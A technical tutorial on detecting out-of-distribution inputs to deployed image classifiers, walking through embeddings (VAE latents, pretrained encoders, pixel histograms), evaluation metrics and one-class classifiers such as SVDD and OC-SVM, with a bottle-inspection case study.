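# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed image classifiers using learned embeddings and one-class classifiers

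## What the detector is for and how its success is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. It is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, and it does well on new pictures that resemble those examples, but it also assigns labels to pictures that do not. Out-of-distribution detection uses a second program, the detector, to check each image the classifier receives and flag those too unlike the training images for their labels to be trusted. One common design turns every image into an embedding, a short vector of numbers that represents it, and learns from the training images alone which region of the vector space is normal. The detector then flags any image whose vector falls outside that region.

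*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory that could have used an out-of-distribution detector. A single overhead camera photographs glass bottles in their packaging, and a neural network sorts the pictures into sound and defective. The developers had 1,195 pictures, and on those they held back for validation, the network reached an F1 score of 93.3% (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so missed defects and false alarms both lower it). During testing on the factory floor, the score was 76.6% over one stretch of 455 pictures. Experts who examined the images found two changes. Ambient light had altered the look of the pictures because the camera's exposure settings did not suit it. Bottles had also begun to arrive with a defect that was absent from the training set, an open mark in the body of the glass.

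*SuperADD* (2026), an entry in an industrial inspection challenge, identifies changes in lighting as a frequent cause of degraded performance. *SPARC* (2026) reports substantial losses under unseen lighting and unseen viewpoints in controlled comparisons. Both papers study systems that detect defects directly rather than classifiers, but the cameras and lamps are similar.

The bottle classifier kept issuing labels throughout this because its last step, the softmax, has no output for "none of these". The softmax exponentiates the raw score for each class and divides each result by their total. The outputs are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities. *One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) gives the example of a classifier trained to separate fruit from vegetables, which will label a cat as one or the other.

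A classifier can report high confidence even when an input is unlike its training data. Softmax exponentiates the raw scores, so a modest lead becomes near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, had an average confidence of 91% in the digit it chose. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that such overconfidence is typical of ReLU networks, a very common type.

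### Kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source and conditions as the classifier's training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source or different conditions. The altered light on the bottle line was a covariate shift: the look of the images changes while the correct label stays the same. With X for the image and Y for its label, the distribution P(X) moves and P(Y|X) does not. The open mark was a semantic shift, in which images show a class or defect that was absent from training. (A purist might object. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift by label sets that do not overlap, and "defective" is still a correct label for a bottle with a hole in it. What is new is the pattern that earns the label.)

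Either shift can occur without the other. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes. In its driving examples, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle category, while familiar traffic at night is a covariate shift. The terms are not used consistently, however. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) use "semantic shift" for known classes that look unfamiliar, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures date from summer.

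Papers also disagree about what a detector should flag. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a broad benchmark, counts covariate-shifted images as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog and a good classifier should recognise it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) agrees that this is the mainstream view but makes an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps answer only for images just like its training data. A bottle-inspection model trained on just over a thousand images seems closer to the exception. We have little reason to expect it to be robust to unusual lighting, so the wider definition of OOD, which includes both semantic and covariate shift, fits inspection better.

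OOD images also vary in how much they differ from the training data. For a classifier of ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles or apples, as near-OOD. They count images of digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD because these differ in low-level statistics as well as in content. Far-OOD images are easier to detect, which is partly a matter of definition. For ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the same benchmark sorts OOD datasets into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors.

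In concept drift, the correct label for the same image changes. Suppose a customer tightens the standard for printed logos, so that a slightly pale print that passed last month now counts as a defect. The image is identical, and so is its embedding, so no detector that takes only images as input can detect this change.

### Learning from one class

Developers can't simply train an ordinary two-class classifier on normal and shifted images, because drift comes after installation and nobody knows in advance whether it will involve a lamp, a lens or a new way for glass to break. Khan and Madden describe the same problem with machine faults, where readings from normal operation are easy to collect but most of the possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them may be expensive or dangerous. Developers can blur or brighten their own training images as substitutes, but, as Abbassi and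 colleagues concede, nothing guarantees that these represent the drifts to come.

One-class classification fits a model to examples of one class only and uses it to accept or reject new examples. The term comes from automatic target recognition. It is often credited to *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization for One-Class Classification*, by Moya and Hush (1996), although *Constrained neural network architectures for target recognition* (1992) already calls for a "one-class classifier". Moya and Hush trained a network on target examples alone, in a way that formed compact, closed boundaries around them. In *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, Moya attributed the failure of many ordinary networks to open boundaries. For example, an open boundary between fruit and vegetables extends indefinitely, so everything on one side counts as fruit, however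 distant it is.

On the bottle line, the one class is "images like those in the training set", which includes both cracked and sound bottles. The image classifier still distinguishes between them.

*One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) describes drawing a boundary around the normal data "with the hope" that it will separate that data from everything else. With only normal examples, a builder can estimate how often the detector will reject normal images, but not how often it will accept foreign ones. Testing therefore requires some foreign images, real or simulated, even if training doesn't.

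### From image to action

A detector of this kind works in five steps.

1. A camera or scanner delivers an image.
2. A fixed procedure turns the image into an embedding. Abbassi and colleagues join features from a trained network to counts of pixel values.
3. The one-class classifier gives the embedding an OOD score, a single number that is higher the more unusual the image.
4. The detector compares the score with a threshold and flags the image if S(x) ≥ λ, where S(x) is the score of image x and λ the threshold.
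5. The system acts on the flag: it withholds the classifier's label, calls a person, or keeps the image out of the data for retraining.

Since the builder has only normal images, a natural policy is to set the threshold λ at the 95th percentile of the scores that fresh normal images receive. One normal image in twenty is then flagged, so a line that photographs 10,000 bottles a day will produce about 500 false alarms on a day when nothing is wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on the fifth step. It is intolerable if every alarm calls a supervisor, but hardly matters if the flagged images are only left out of a retraining set of 10,000. Abbassi and colleagues intend their detector for retraining. Their system periodically adjusts the classifier on recent production images that the classifier itself has labelled, so a wrong label that the detector misses is used to train the classifier.

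Flagging one image is a different task from testing whether a whole batch has drifted. With the threshold above, 400 normal bottles should yield about 20 flags, give or take four or five. If 400 bottles from one work shift yield 60 flags, something has almost certainly changed, even though any one of the 60 might be a normal bottle with a bad score. The batch test is more powerful because it combines weak evidence from many images, but it can't identify which images to set aside.

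Other designs keep the threshold and the action but compute the score differently. The simplest is Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence-based detector, which flags an image when the classifier assigns a low probability to its chosen label (the maximum softmax probability). Outlier-trained detectors drop the one-class restriction and learn from known foreign images. In the best-known version, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained the classifier further so that it spread its probability evenly over all labels when given an outlier. This usually improves detection considerably, though Yang and colleagues caution that the result can depend heavily on how the training outliers relate to those that appear later.

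### Measuring a detector

Most research papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images flagged against the share of ID images flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD image scores as more unusual than a random ID image, with a tie counting as half. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD images score 4, 5 and 7. The OOD image has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

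AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a score can be useless as a probability and still detect outliers well. For example, the digit classifier gave random noise 91% confidence, but it tended to give real digits even more, and the maximum softmax probability separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

The AUROC involves no particular threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods and less so for running a factory. As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, a deployed detector works at a single threshold and pays for its false alarms there. The usual supplement is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. Set the threshold so that the detector flags 95 of every 100 OOD images, then count how many of every 100 ID images it flags as well; if the answer is 40, the FPR95 is 40%. The two measures can leave quite different impressions. On CIFAR-10, a standard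 set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.893 for the maximum softmax probability, which sounds respectable. The FPR95 was 34.9%. (Training on outliers brought the figures to 0.978 and 9.5%.)

That 34.9% false-positive rate is a bigger problem when OOD images are rare. In a stream of 10,000 images of which 100 are OOD, the detector would flag 95 of the OOD images and about 3,455 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD images are.

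Some papers define the FPR95 the other way round. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID images as the positives. The threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, and the FPR95 is the share of OOD images it also accepts. The same detector can have different values under the two definitions, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, states both. The reversed version is arguably closer to practice, since a builder can set its threshold using ID images alone.

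Both measures assess how well the detector recognises foreign images. The owner of a production line is more likely to care whether the classifier's label is wrong, and Ferreira and colleagues stress that not all OOD images are dangerous and not all ID images are safe. Abbassi and colleagues therefore divide all images into four groups, according to whether the classifier's label was right and whether the filter let the image through. Under this scheme, a foreign image that the detector correctly flags still counts as a false rejection if the classifier labelled it correctly.

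On the bottle line, the system applies a confidence filter before it uses any embedding. The filter accepts an image if its maximum softmax probability, after a standard correction for overconfidence, is at least 0.58.

| Share of all images | Validation | Production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True acceptance (label right, image accepted) | 91.9% | 65.5% |
| False acceptance (label wrong, image accepted) | 3.8% | 30.5% |
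| True rejection (label wrong, image rejected) | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| False rejection (label right, image rejected) | 1.7% | 1.8% |

The classifier mislabeled 6.4% of the validation images, and the filter stopped about 41% of those mistakes. In production, the classifier mislabeled 32.7% of images, and the filter stopped fewer than 7% of the mistakes.

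## How an image becomes an embedding: latent features and pixel statistics

A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a bottle holds 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 50,176 pixels. Comparing two photographs number by number works badly because moving an undamaged bottle three pixels to the left changes thousands of values, while a crack may change only a few hundred. A good embedding changes only when something important in the image changes.

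An OOD detector can't flag a change to an image that leaves its embedding the same, because any one-class classifier gives identical embeddings the same score. The embedding also needs to leave out harmless variation, which would otherwise obscure the changes that matter. In practice, builders take most of their features from a neural network trained for another task, and that task largely determines what information the features keep.

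### Features from the classifier itself

A neural network transforms an image layer by layer. The last hidden layer produces a vector z, and the classifier computes its raw score for each class as a weighted sum of the entries of z. On the bottle line, the classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network whose z has 512 entries. The classifier computes z for every image anyway, so using it as the embedding requires no extra computation. This remains a common choice. For example, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) passes the vectors from just before the classification layer of three networks to drift detectors from open-source libraries.

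The last hidden layer keeps the information that separates the known classes. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores, which is a single weighted sum of the entries of z. The training loss therefore depends on z along only one direction out of 512. Information in the other directions remains only as a by-product of the earlier layers. A new kind of defect may well change z in those directions, but training does not ensure that it will.

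Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, argue that this is the wrong layer for the job. They trained a ResNet on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and plotted its last-layer features in two dimensions. The familiar images formed ten small clusters, and foreign photographs formed a large one. When they added a second foreign dataset, the two kinds became much harder to separate. At an earlier layer, all the familiar images lay in one cluster with the foreign ones spread around it. Their explanation is that late layers hold features peculiar to each class, while early layers hold features that the training images share. A one-class classifier has to enclose all the normal images, and one cluster is easier to enclose than ten. (Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two can distort distances, so the plots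 illustrate the argument better than they prove it.)

The output of an early layer is too big to use directly. It consists of a stack of maps, one for each filter, and each map records how strongly its filter responds at every position in the image. Abdelzad and colleagues reduce each map to one number by averaging:

q_k = (1 / (w × h)) × Σ |f_ijk|

Here f_ijk is the response of filter k at position (i, j), w and h are the width and height of the map, and the sum runs over all positions. Averaging reduces a stack of 64 maps, each 32 by 32, from 65,536 numbers to 64. The averages keep how much of a texture or edge direction the image contains but not where it appears, so identical scratches near the neck and near the base of a bottle give almost the same vector.

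Choosing which early layer to use is awkward for a one-class method. Abdelzad and colleagues fitted a one-class classifier to every layer and kept the layer that made the fewest errors on a mixture of familiar and foreign images. The choice of layer therefore depends on foreign images, although the classifier never trains on them. The same layer was best with each of four foreign datasets, which suggests that the choice isn't very sensitive to which foreign images are used. But the best layer changed with the training data, so a factory can't simply reuse the layer chosen for CIFAR-10.

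### General pretrained encoders

A vision encoder is a network trained on a large, varied set of images so that its output vectors are useful for many tasks. The builder downloads one and uses it unchanged. CLIP, for instance, was trained to match 400 million images with their captions. DINO was trained to produce similar vectors for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image, without labels or captions.

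*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared several such encoders, whose vectors have between 512 and 1,536 entries, for monitoring the cameras of self-driving cars. With a separate encoder, the detector needs no access to the inside of the classifier, which a supplier may keep secret, and it benefits from training on far more than a thousand pictures of bottles. The drawback is that a second network has to run on every image. On a data-centre graphics processor, the encoders handled between 16 and 64 large images a second, which is plenty for many production lines, but cheap hardware beside the conveyor may be too slow.

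Encoders trained on captions or labels can retain information about how a picture was processed as well as what it shows. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for this. They compressed, sharpened or resized photographs by varying amounts, computed the embeddings, and trained a linear classifier to predict the treatment from the embedding alone. With CLIP-type encoders, the classifier correctly identified an image's JPEG compression level, out of six, more than 80% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Such differences are often invisible.

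Embeddings also retain traces of the camera. People use some cameras mostly for birds and others mostly for parties, so a photograph's content could reveal which camera took it. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked the central 95% of each photograph before computing its embedding. The linear classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer from nine options with over 20% accuracy for every CLIP-type encoder, and over 30% for some, where guessing gives 11%. In a separate test without masks, they looked up each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. With CLIP, 70% of these neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other) as the photograph, compared with 54% for DINOv2, a successor to DINO.

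Self-supervised encoders such as DINO generally kept the fewest traces of image processing, probably because they are trained to treat recoloured and distorted copies of an image as equivalent. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without such copies, and the version trained with them kept fewer traces.

This can both help and hurt drift detection. A CLIP embedding would probably register the badly exposed bottle pictures, as the owner would want, but it would probably also register a new compression setting in the camera's software, which might not harm the classifier. An encoder trained to ignore such changes should raise fewer of these false alarms, but it is more likely to miss a problem with the lamp.

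### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained to reproduce images. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, so it needs no labels. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder maps each image to a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector.

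For every latent dimension i, the encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. The program then draws a random number ε_i from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

z_i = μ_i + σ_i × ε_i

The decoder rebuilds the image from z. A network learns by following the slope of its loss, but it can't compute a slope through a random draw. This formula puts all the randomness in ε_i, so the slope with respect to μ_i and σ_i is easy to compute.

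The loss has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + Σ ½(μ_i² + σ_i² − log σ_i² − 1)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each cloud is from a standard normal distribution. It is zero when μ_i = 0 and σ_i = 1, and grows as the cloud moves away from the origin or becomes narrower, so encoding an image more precisely increases it. A dimension with μ_i = 1 and σ_i = 0.5 contributes 0.82, and one with μ_i = 2 and σ_i = 0.1 contributes 3.8. The noise makes neighbouring vectors decode to similar images, and the KL term keeps the training images packed around the origin. Together they produce a fairly smooth region, which suits a one-class classifier better than scattered clusters.

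*CR-VAE* (2023) describes the short vector as a way to make the encoder discard irrelevant information. Irrelevant here means unnecessary for rebuilding the image, and such information may still matter for inspection. Suppose the reconstruction error is the mean squared error and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the copy omits a mark that covers 1% of the picture and differs from the glass by 0.5, the error rises by 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. If the whole copy is too dark by a barely noticeable 0.05, the error rises by the same amount, 0.05² = 0.0025. Training to reduce this error therefore favors encoding a slight change of lighting as much as a conspicuous mark.

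Reconstruction error alone is a simpler OOD score than one based on the latent vector, but it often fails because an autoencoder can copy unfamiliar images well. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder only on handwritten zeros, and it reconstructed some other digits more accurately than it did about half of the new zeros. Such digits can still lie far from the training images in latent space, so a detector that uses the latent vector's position can catch them even when the reconstruction error is low.

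Latent vectors do not always separate out-of-distribution images from normal ones either. Keser and colleagues found that, in driving scenes, the latent vectors of ordinary autoencoders separated synthetic rain from clear weather barely better than chance.

### Posterior collapse

The two terms of the VAE loss conflict, and the KL term can outweigh the reconstruction term. A latent dimension with μ_i = 1 and σ_i = 0.5 adds 0.82 to the KL term, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. Otherwise the loss is lower if the encoder outputs μ_i = 0 and σ_i = 1 for every image and the decoder doesn't use the dimension. Researchers call this posterior collapse, because the encoder's distribution for each image (the posterior) becomes identical to the standard normal (the prior). *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*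 (2019) defines it as the case where this happens for every input. The latent vector then carries no information about the image.

*Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (2021) reports that total collapse is less common than partial collapse, in which a large share of the latent dimensions collapse while the others continue to work. Partial collapse may not matter for generating images, since the decoder may still produce good ones. It matters more for a detector, because the latent vector is its only information about the image.

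In linear models, where the mathematics is tractable, *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) traces collapse to the prior's pull on the means. The balance between the reconstruction and KL terms depends partly on whether the program sums the squared error over all the pixel values or averages it. For a 224-by-224 colour image, averaging makes the reconstruction term 150,528 times smaller relative to the KL term, so collapse becomes much more likely unless the builder compensates. Abbassi and colleagues name mean squared error as the loss of their VAE but give no weight for the KL term, so it is hard to judge how close their model came to collapse.

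The damage also depends on which vector serves as the embedding. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) mentions using either the encoder's whole distribution or its mean vector μ. A program could also use a random sample z. A collapsed dimension of μ is zero for every image, which is useless but harmless, whereas the same dimension of z is pure noise, drawn from the same distribution for normal and foreign images. Using μ also gives the same photograph the same score every time. Abbassi and colleagues do not specify which they used.

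### The pixel histogram

A pixel histogram needs no training. Abbassi and colleagues divide the range of pixel values into buckets, count the pixels in each bucket, and divide each count by height × width to get a share of the image. They do this separately for the red, green and blue channels and join the three lists in that order.

For example, a single channel of a tiny image might have eight pixels with values 40, 50, 70, 80, 90, 100, 130 and 140. Four equal buckets divide the full range of pixel values, 0 to 255, into 0–63, 64–127, 128–191 and 192–255. Two pixels fall into the first bucket, four into the second, two into the third and none into the last, so the histogram is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0).

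Brightening the image by a factor of 1.5 changes the pixels to 60, 75, 105, 120, 135, 150, 195 and 210, and the histogram becomes (0.125, 0.375, 0.25, 0.25). A factor of 2.5 pushes the two brightest pixels past 255, the top of the camera's scale, and gives (0, 0.25, 0.125, 0.625). The largest change in any bucket is 0.25 in the first case and 0.625 in the second. A change in lighting therefore alters the histogram directly, and a larger change alters it more.

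The response is somewhat jerky because a change in a pixel's value registers only when it crosses a bucket edge. A rise from 63 to 64 moves the pixel into the next bucket, but a rise from 70 to 120 does not. These jumps mostly average out in a real image with thousands of pixels of many shades.

Shuffling the eight pixels does not change the histogram, because it records only how many pixels have each value, not where they are. A photograph and a random scramble of its pixels therefore have identical histograms. On the other production line that Abbassi and colleagues studied, a camera checks logos and text printed on popsicle sticks, and one known defect is an off-centre print. If the ink and background are otherwise the same, a centred and an off-centre print have nearly identical histograms.

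Counting each channel separately loses the combinations of colours too. An image that is half pure red and half pure green has the same three histograms as one that is half yellow and half black. (In both, half the pixels have full red, half have full green, and none have any blue.)

Histograms are also weak at detecting small defects. A mark that covers 1% of the picture can change the share of pixels in any bucket by at most 0.01, however odd it looks, whereas dimming the lamp affects every pixel. A histogram should therefore be good at catching the altered light on the bottle line and poor at catching the open mark in the glass.

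### Joining the two

Abbassi and colleagues combine a VAE, which they describe as the source of semantic features, with a histogram to capture colours and shades that the VAE may overlook. These roles must overlap somewhat, since a VAE trained on squared error can reduce that error by encoding brightness. But the VAE learns an encoding that suits the training images, so its response to much stronger light is hard to predict, while the histogram's response can be calculated directly from the change in pixel values.

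The VAE is small. Its encoder has three convolutional layers, each with max pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping the largest value in each small patch, followed by two ordinary hidden layers. The decoder has the same structure in reverse. To reduce the risk of posterior collapse, Abbassi and colleagues first train the network on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 images of normal and defective items in fifteen categories of object and texture. They then fine-tune it for the product at hand, rather than training it from scratch on the thousand or so bottle pictures. This is sensible, but they don't test a VAE trained from scratch, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also list artificially blurred, brightened and sharpened images among the pretraining material, and later use the same kinds of image to validate the detector, which makes the validation less independent than it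 appears.

The final embedding uses 64 latent features and a histogram with a "bucket size" of 10. These were the smallest settings tried, and they gave the largest differences between original and artificially shifted images. "Bucket size" probably means the number of buckets per channel, not the width of each bucket. A width of 10 values would require 26 buckets per channel, or 78 histogram entries in total. Abbassi and colleagues say that raising the bucket size increases the size of the space, and they describe 10 as a reduced dimension. Both descriptions fit a count and contradict a width. The measured differences also shrink as the setting goes from 10 to 30, as expected if the same pixels are spread over more and narrower buckets.

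On that reading, the histogram has 3 × 10 = 30 entries and the whole embedding has 64 + 30 = 94. Each bottle picture has about 1,600 times as many values as its embedding.

More recent work also supports combining learned and hand-made features. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that distances in a learned feature space don't capture differences the network has learned to discard. If the network gives little weight to texture or fine detail, a shift in texture may go unnoticed. A few black pixels can be an obvious anomaly in the image but barely change the latent features.

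DISC adds noise of several strengths to an image, cleans it each time with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise), and compares the noisy and cleaned versions. Some comparisons use learned features, while others use pixel error, local structure, or histograms of texture patterns and of fine and coarse detail. DISC joins the results into one vector per image and fits an isolation forest to the vectors from normal images only.

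With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, DISC reached an average AUROC of 0.83. A diffusion-based detector that used only pixel error reached 0.75, while a simpler distance-based detector reached 0.84. The improvement over pixel error alone is decent evidence that different measurements complement each other. It is weaker evidence for pixel histograms in particular, because DISC's histograms count patterns among neighbouring pixels and would change if the pixels were shuffled. DISC is also much slower, because the diffusion model has to process every image at several noise levels.

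### Scale and the number of columns

Two vectors joined end to end may have very different scales. Histogram entries are shares between 0 and 1, while latent features have no fixed limits. For the glass bottles, the largest difference between an original and a shifted image averaged 4.0 to 4.5 in the latent part and 0.3 to 0.6 in the histogram.

Such a gap affects any detector that uses ordinary (Euclidean) distance. If two images differ by 4 in the latent part and by 0.5 in the histogram, the distance between the joined vectors is √(4² + 0.5²), or 4.03, so the histogram adds less than 1%. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, doesn't help, because the larger part also dominates the direction.

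The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Denouden and colleagues did something similar when they added a latent distance to a reconstruction error, dividing each by its standard deviation so that neither would dominate. Standardising still leaves the two parts unequal. Each standardised column adds 1, on average, to a normal image's squared distance from the mean, so the latent part contributes 64 and the histogram 30. Giving them equal influence also requires dividing each part by the square root of its number of columns.

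The Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the columns' units because it measures distance relative to the data's spread in each direction. It also accounts for correlations between columns. But it requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible for this embedding because the ten shares in each colour channel always add up to 1. The tenth share follows from the other nine, so at most 91 of the 94 columns are independent. Dropping one bucket per channel or adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal solves this. Buckets that are empty in every training image also make the matrix impossible to invert, and they break standardisation because their standard deviation is zero.

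The isolation forest that Abbassi and colleagues use is unaffected by the units of each column. It repeatedly picks a column at random and cuts the data at a random point between that column's smallest and largest values. Multiplying a column by a thousand moves the cut along with the data, so the data are split the same way. They describe no rescaling before joining the latent features and pixel statistics, and they don't need any with this detector.

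Each part's influence on the score depends on how many columns it has. With 64 latent features and 30 histogram entries, a random pick selects a histogram entry 32% of the time. With 1,024 latent features, the largest number tested, it would do so less than 3% of the time, and the histogram would barely affect the score. Latent dimensions that have collapsed into noise are as likely to be picked as any other column.

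If no training image contains very bright pixels, the column for the brightest bucket is zero for every training image, so the forest cannot split on it. A badly overexposed image may have most of its pixels in that bucket, but the column will not affect whether the forest flags it. The forest can still flag the image, but only through the latent features and the reduced counts in the darker buckets.

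## How one-class classifiers draw a boundary around normal data

The threshold on a one-class classifier's OOD score divides the embedding space into a region the detector accepts and a region it flags. The shape of the accepted region depends on how the method computes the score, and some differences between methods appear even when the embedding is a single number, such as image brightness. Suppose the training images have brightness 1, 2 and 3, and two new images have brightness 10 and 1,000. Both new images are well outside the training range, but some methods can't distinguish them from the training images, or from each other.

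### Distance from the mean and from the neighbours

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an embedding lies from the average training embedding:

S(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the training embeddings and V is their covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how each pair of columns varies together. With one column, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the mean. The training values 1, 2 and 3 have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the new images score 8 and 998.

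The covariances matter once there are more columns. Suppose two standardised columns have a correlation of 0.9, as red and green brightness might if the lamp flickers. An image that is 2 standard deviations high in both scores 2.1. An image that is 2 high in one and 2 low in the other scores 8.9, although its ordinary distance from the mean is the same. A detector that checked each column separately would miss that the second combination is much more unusual.

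This score accepts an ellipsoid around the mean, which fits poorly if the normal images form several clusters. In the ten tight clusters that Abdelzad and colleagues found in their classifier's last layer, the overall mean could easily fall in an empty gap, and a foreign image there would get the best possible score. A builder with class labels can instead compute a mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest one. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. The 94-column embedding of the bottle pictures has 4,465 variances and covariances, which about a thousand images can estimate tolerably. The 512 columns of the bottle classifier's own last layer have 131,328. Inverting a badly estimated matrix amplifies the errors, because directions in which the training images happen to vary little get enormous weight.

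The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the normal data. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average distance from x to its k nearest training points, though other versions use only the distance to the kth. With k = 2, the image of brightness 10 scores 7.5, the average of its distances to the training points at 3 and 2, and the image of brightness 1,000 scores 997.5. An image in the gap between two clusters also gets a high score, since all its neighbours are far away.

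The choice of k is a compromise. With k = 1, a single foreign picture in the training set makes everything near it look normal. With k = 50, a legitimate group of 20 unusual bottles looks foreign, because at least 31 of each bottle's 50 nearest neighbours are outside the group.

### The smallest sphere

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004, encloses most of the training embeddings in the smallest possible sphere. As Perera and colleagues set it out, the program chooses a centre a and a radius r to

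minimise r² + C Σ ξ_i

subject to ‖x_i − a‖² ≤ r² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The slack ξ_i is zero for a training point inside the sphere and positive for one outside. C sets the penalty for leaving points out. If C is very large, the sphere has to contain every training point, and one stray image can make it much too large. With training values of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the smallest interval that holds all four has its centre at 5.5 and a radius of 4.5, so the detector would accept 6 and 7 even though no training value is close to them.

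A sphere has the same radius in every direction, which suits few real embeddings. The usual fix is a kernel, a function K(x, y) that measures the similarity of two embeddings. The most common is the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel K(x, y) equals 1 when the embeddings x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. A kernel is a dot product between transformed vectors Φ(x) and Φ(y) in a space with many more dimensions. The SVDD calculation uses the training data only through dot products, so a program can replace each dot product with K and never compute Φ. A sphere in the transformed space can correspond to a curved region in the original space, or to several separate regions.

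### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, wanted a simple region such that a new normal point falls outside it with a probability chosen in advance. Their one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) looks for a flat boundary, a hyperplane, that separates the transformed training points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

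minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νN)) Σ ξ_i − b

subject to w · Φ(x_i) ≥ b − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

N is the number of training images, and w and b fix the direction and position of the hyperplane. Its distance from the origin is b/‖w‖, so the objective favors a large b and a small ‖w‖. The slacks again let some points fall on the wrong side.

With the Gaussian kernel, the origin is a reasonable stand-in for foreign images. Every transformed point has length 1, since K(x, x) = 1, and a foreign image far from the training data has a dot product near 0 with every training point. Its dot product with w is therefore also near 0, so it falls on the origin's side of the boundary.

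Solving the problem gives every training image a weight α_i. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νN). The detector accepts a new image if

Σ α_i K(x_i, x) ≥ b

A one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) computes a weighted average of the new image's similarity to the training images and flags the image if the average is too low. Training images with a weight above zero are the support vectors, and the detector can discard the rest.

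Because the weights are capped, ν is an upper bound on the share of training images left outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. With 1,000 training images and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 1/50, or 0.02. The solution gives every training image outside the boundary the full 0.02. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 50 images, or 5%, can lie outside. The cap also means that at least 50 images must have nonzero weights, which makes them support vectors.

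Both bounds apply only to the training images. The false alarm rate on new images can be much higher than ν, although *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes ν as the probability that a new, regular observation falls outside the boundary. Suppose ν is 0.05 and σ is so small that no two of the 1,000 training images are noticeably similar. The best solution then gives every image a weight of 0.001, and b is also 0.001. Every training image sits exactly on the boundary and none lies outside, so both bounds hold. But any new normal bottle has a similarity of about 0 to every training image, so the detector flags it, and the false alarm rate is 100%.

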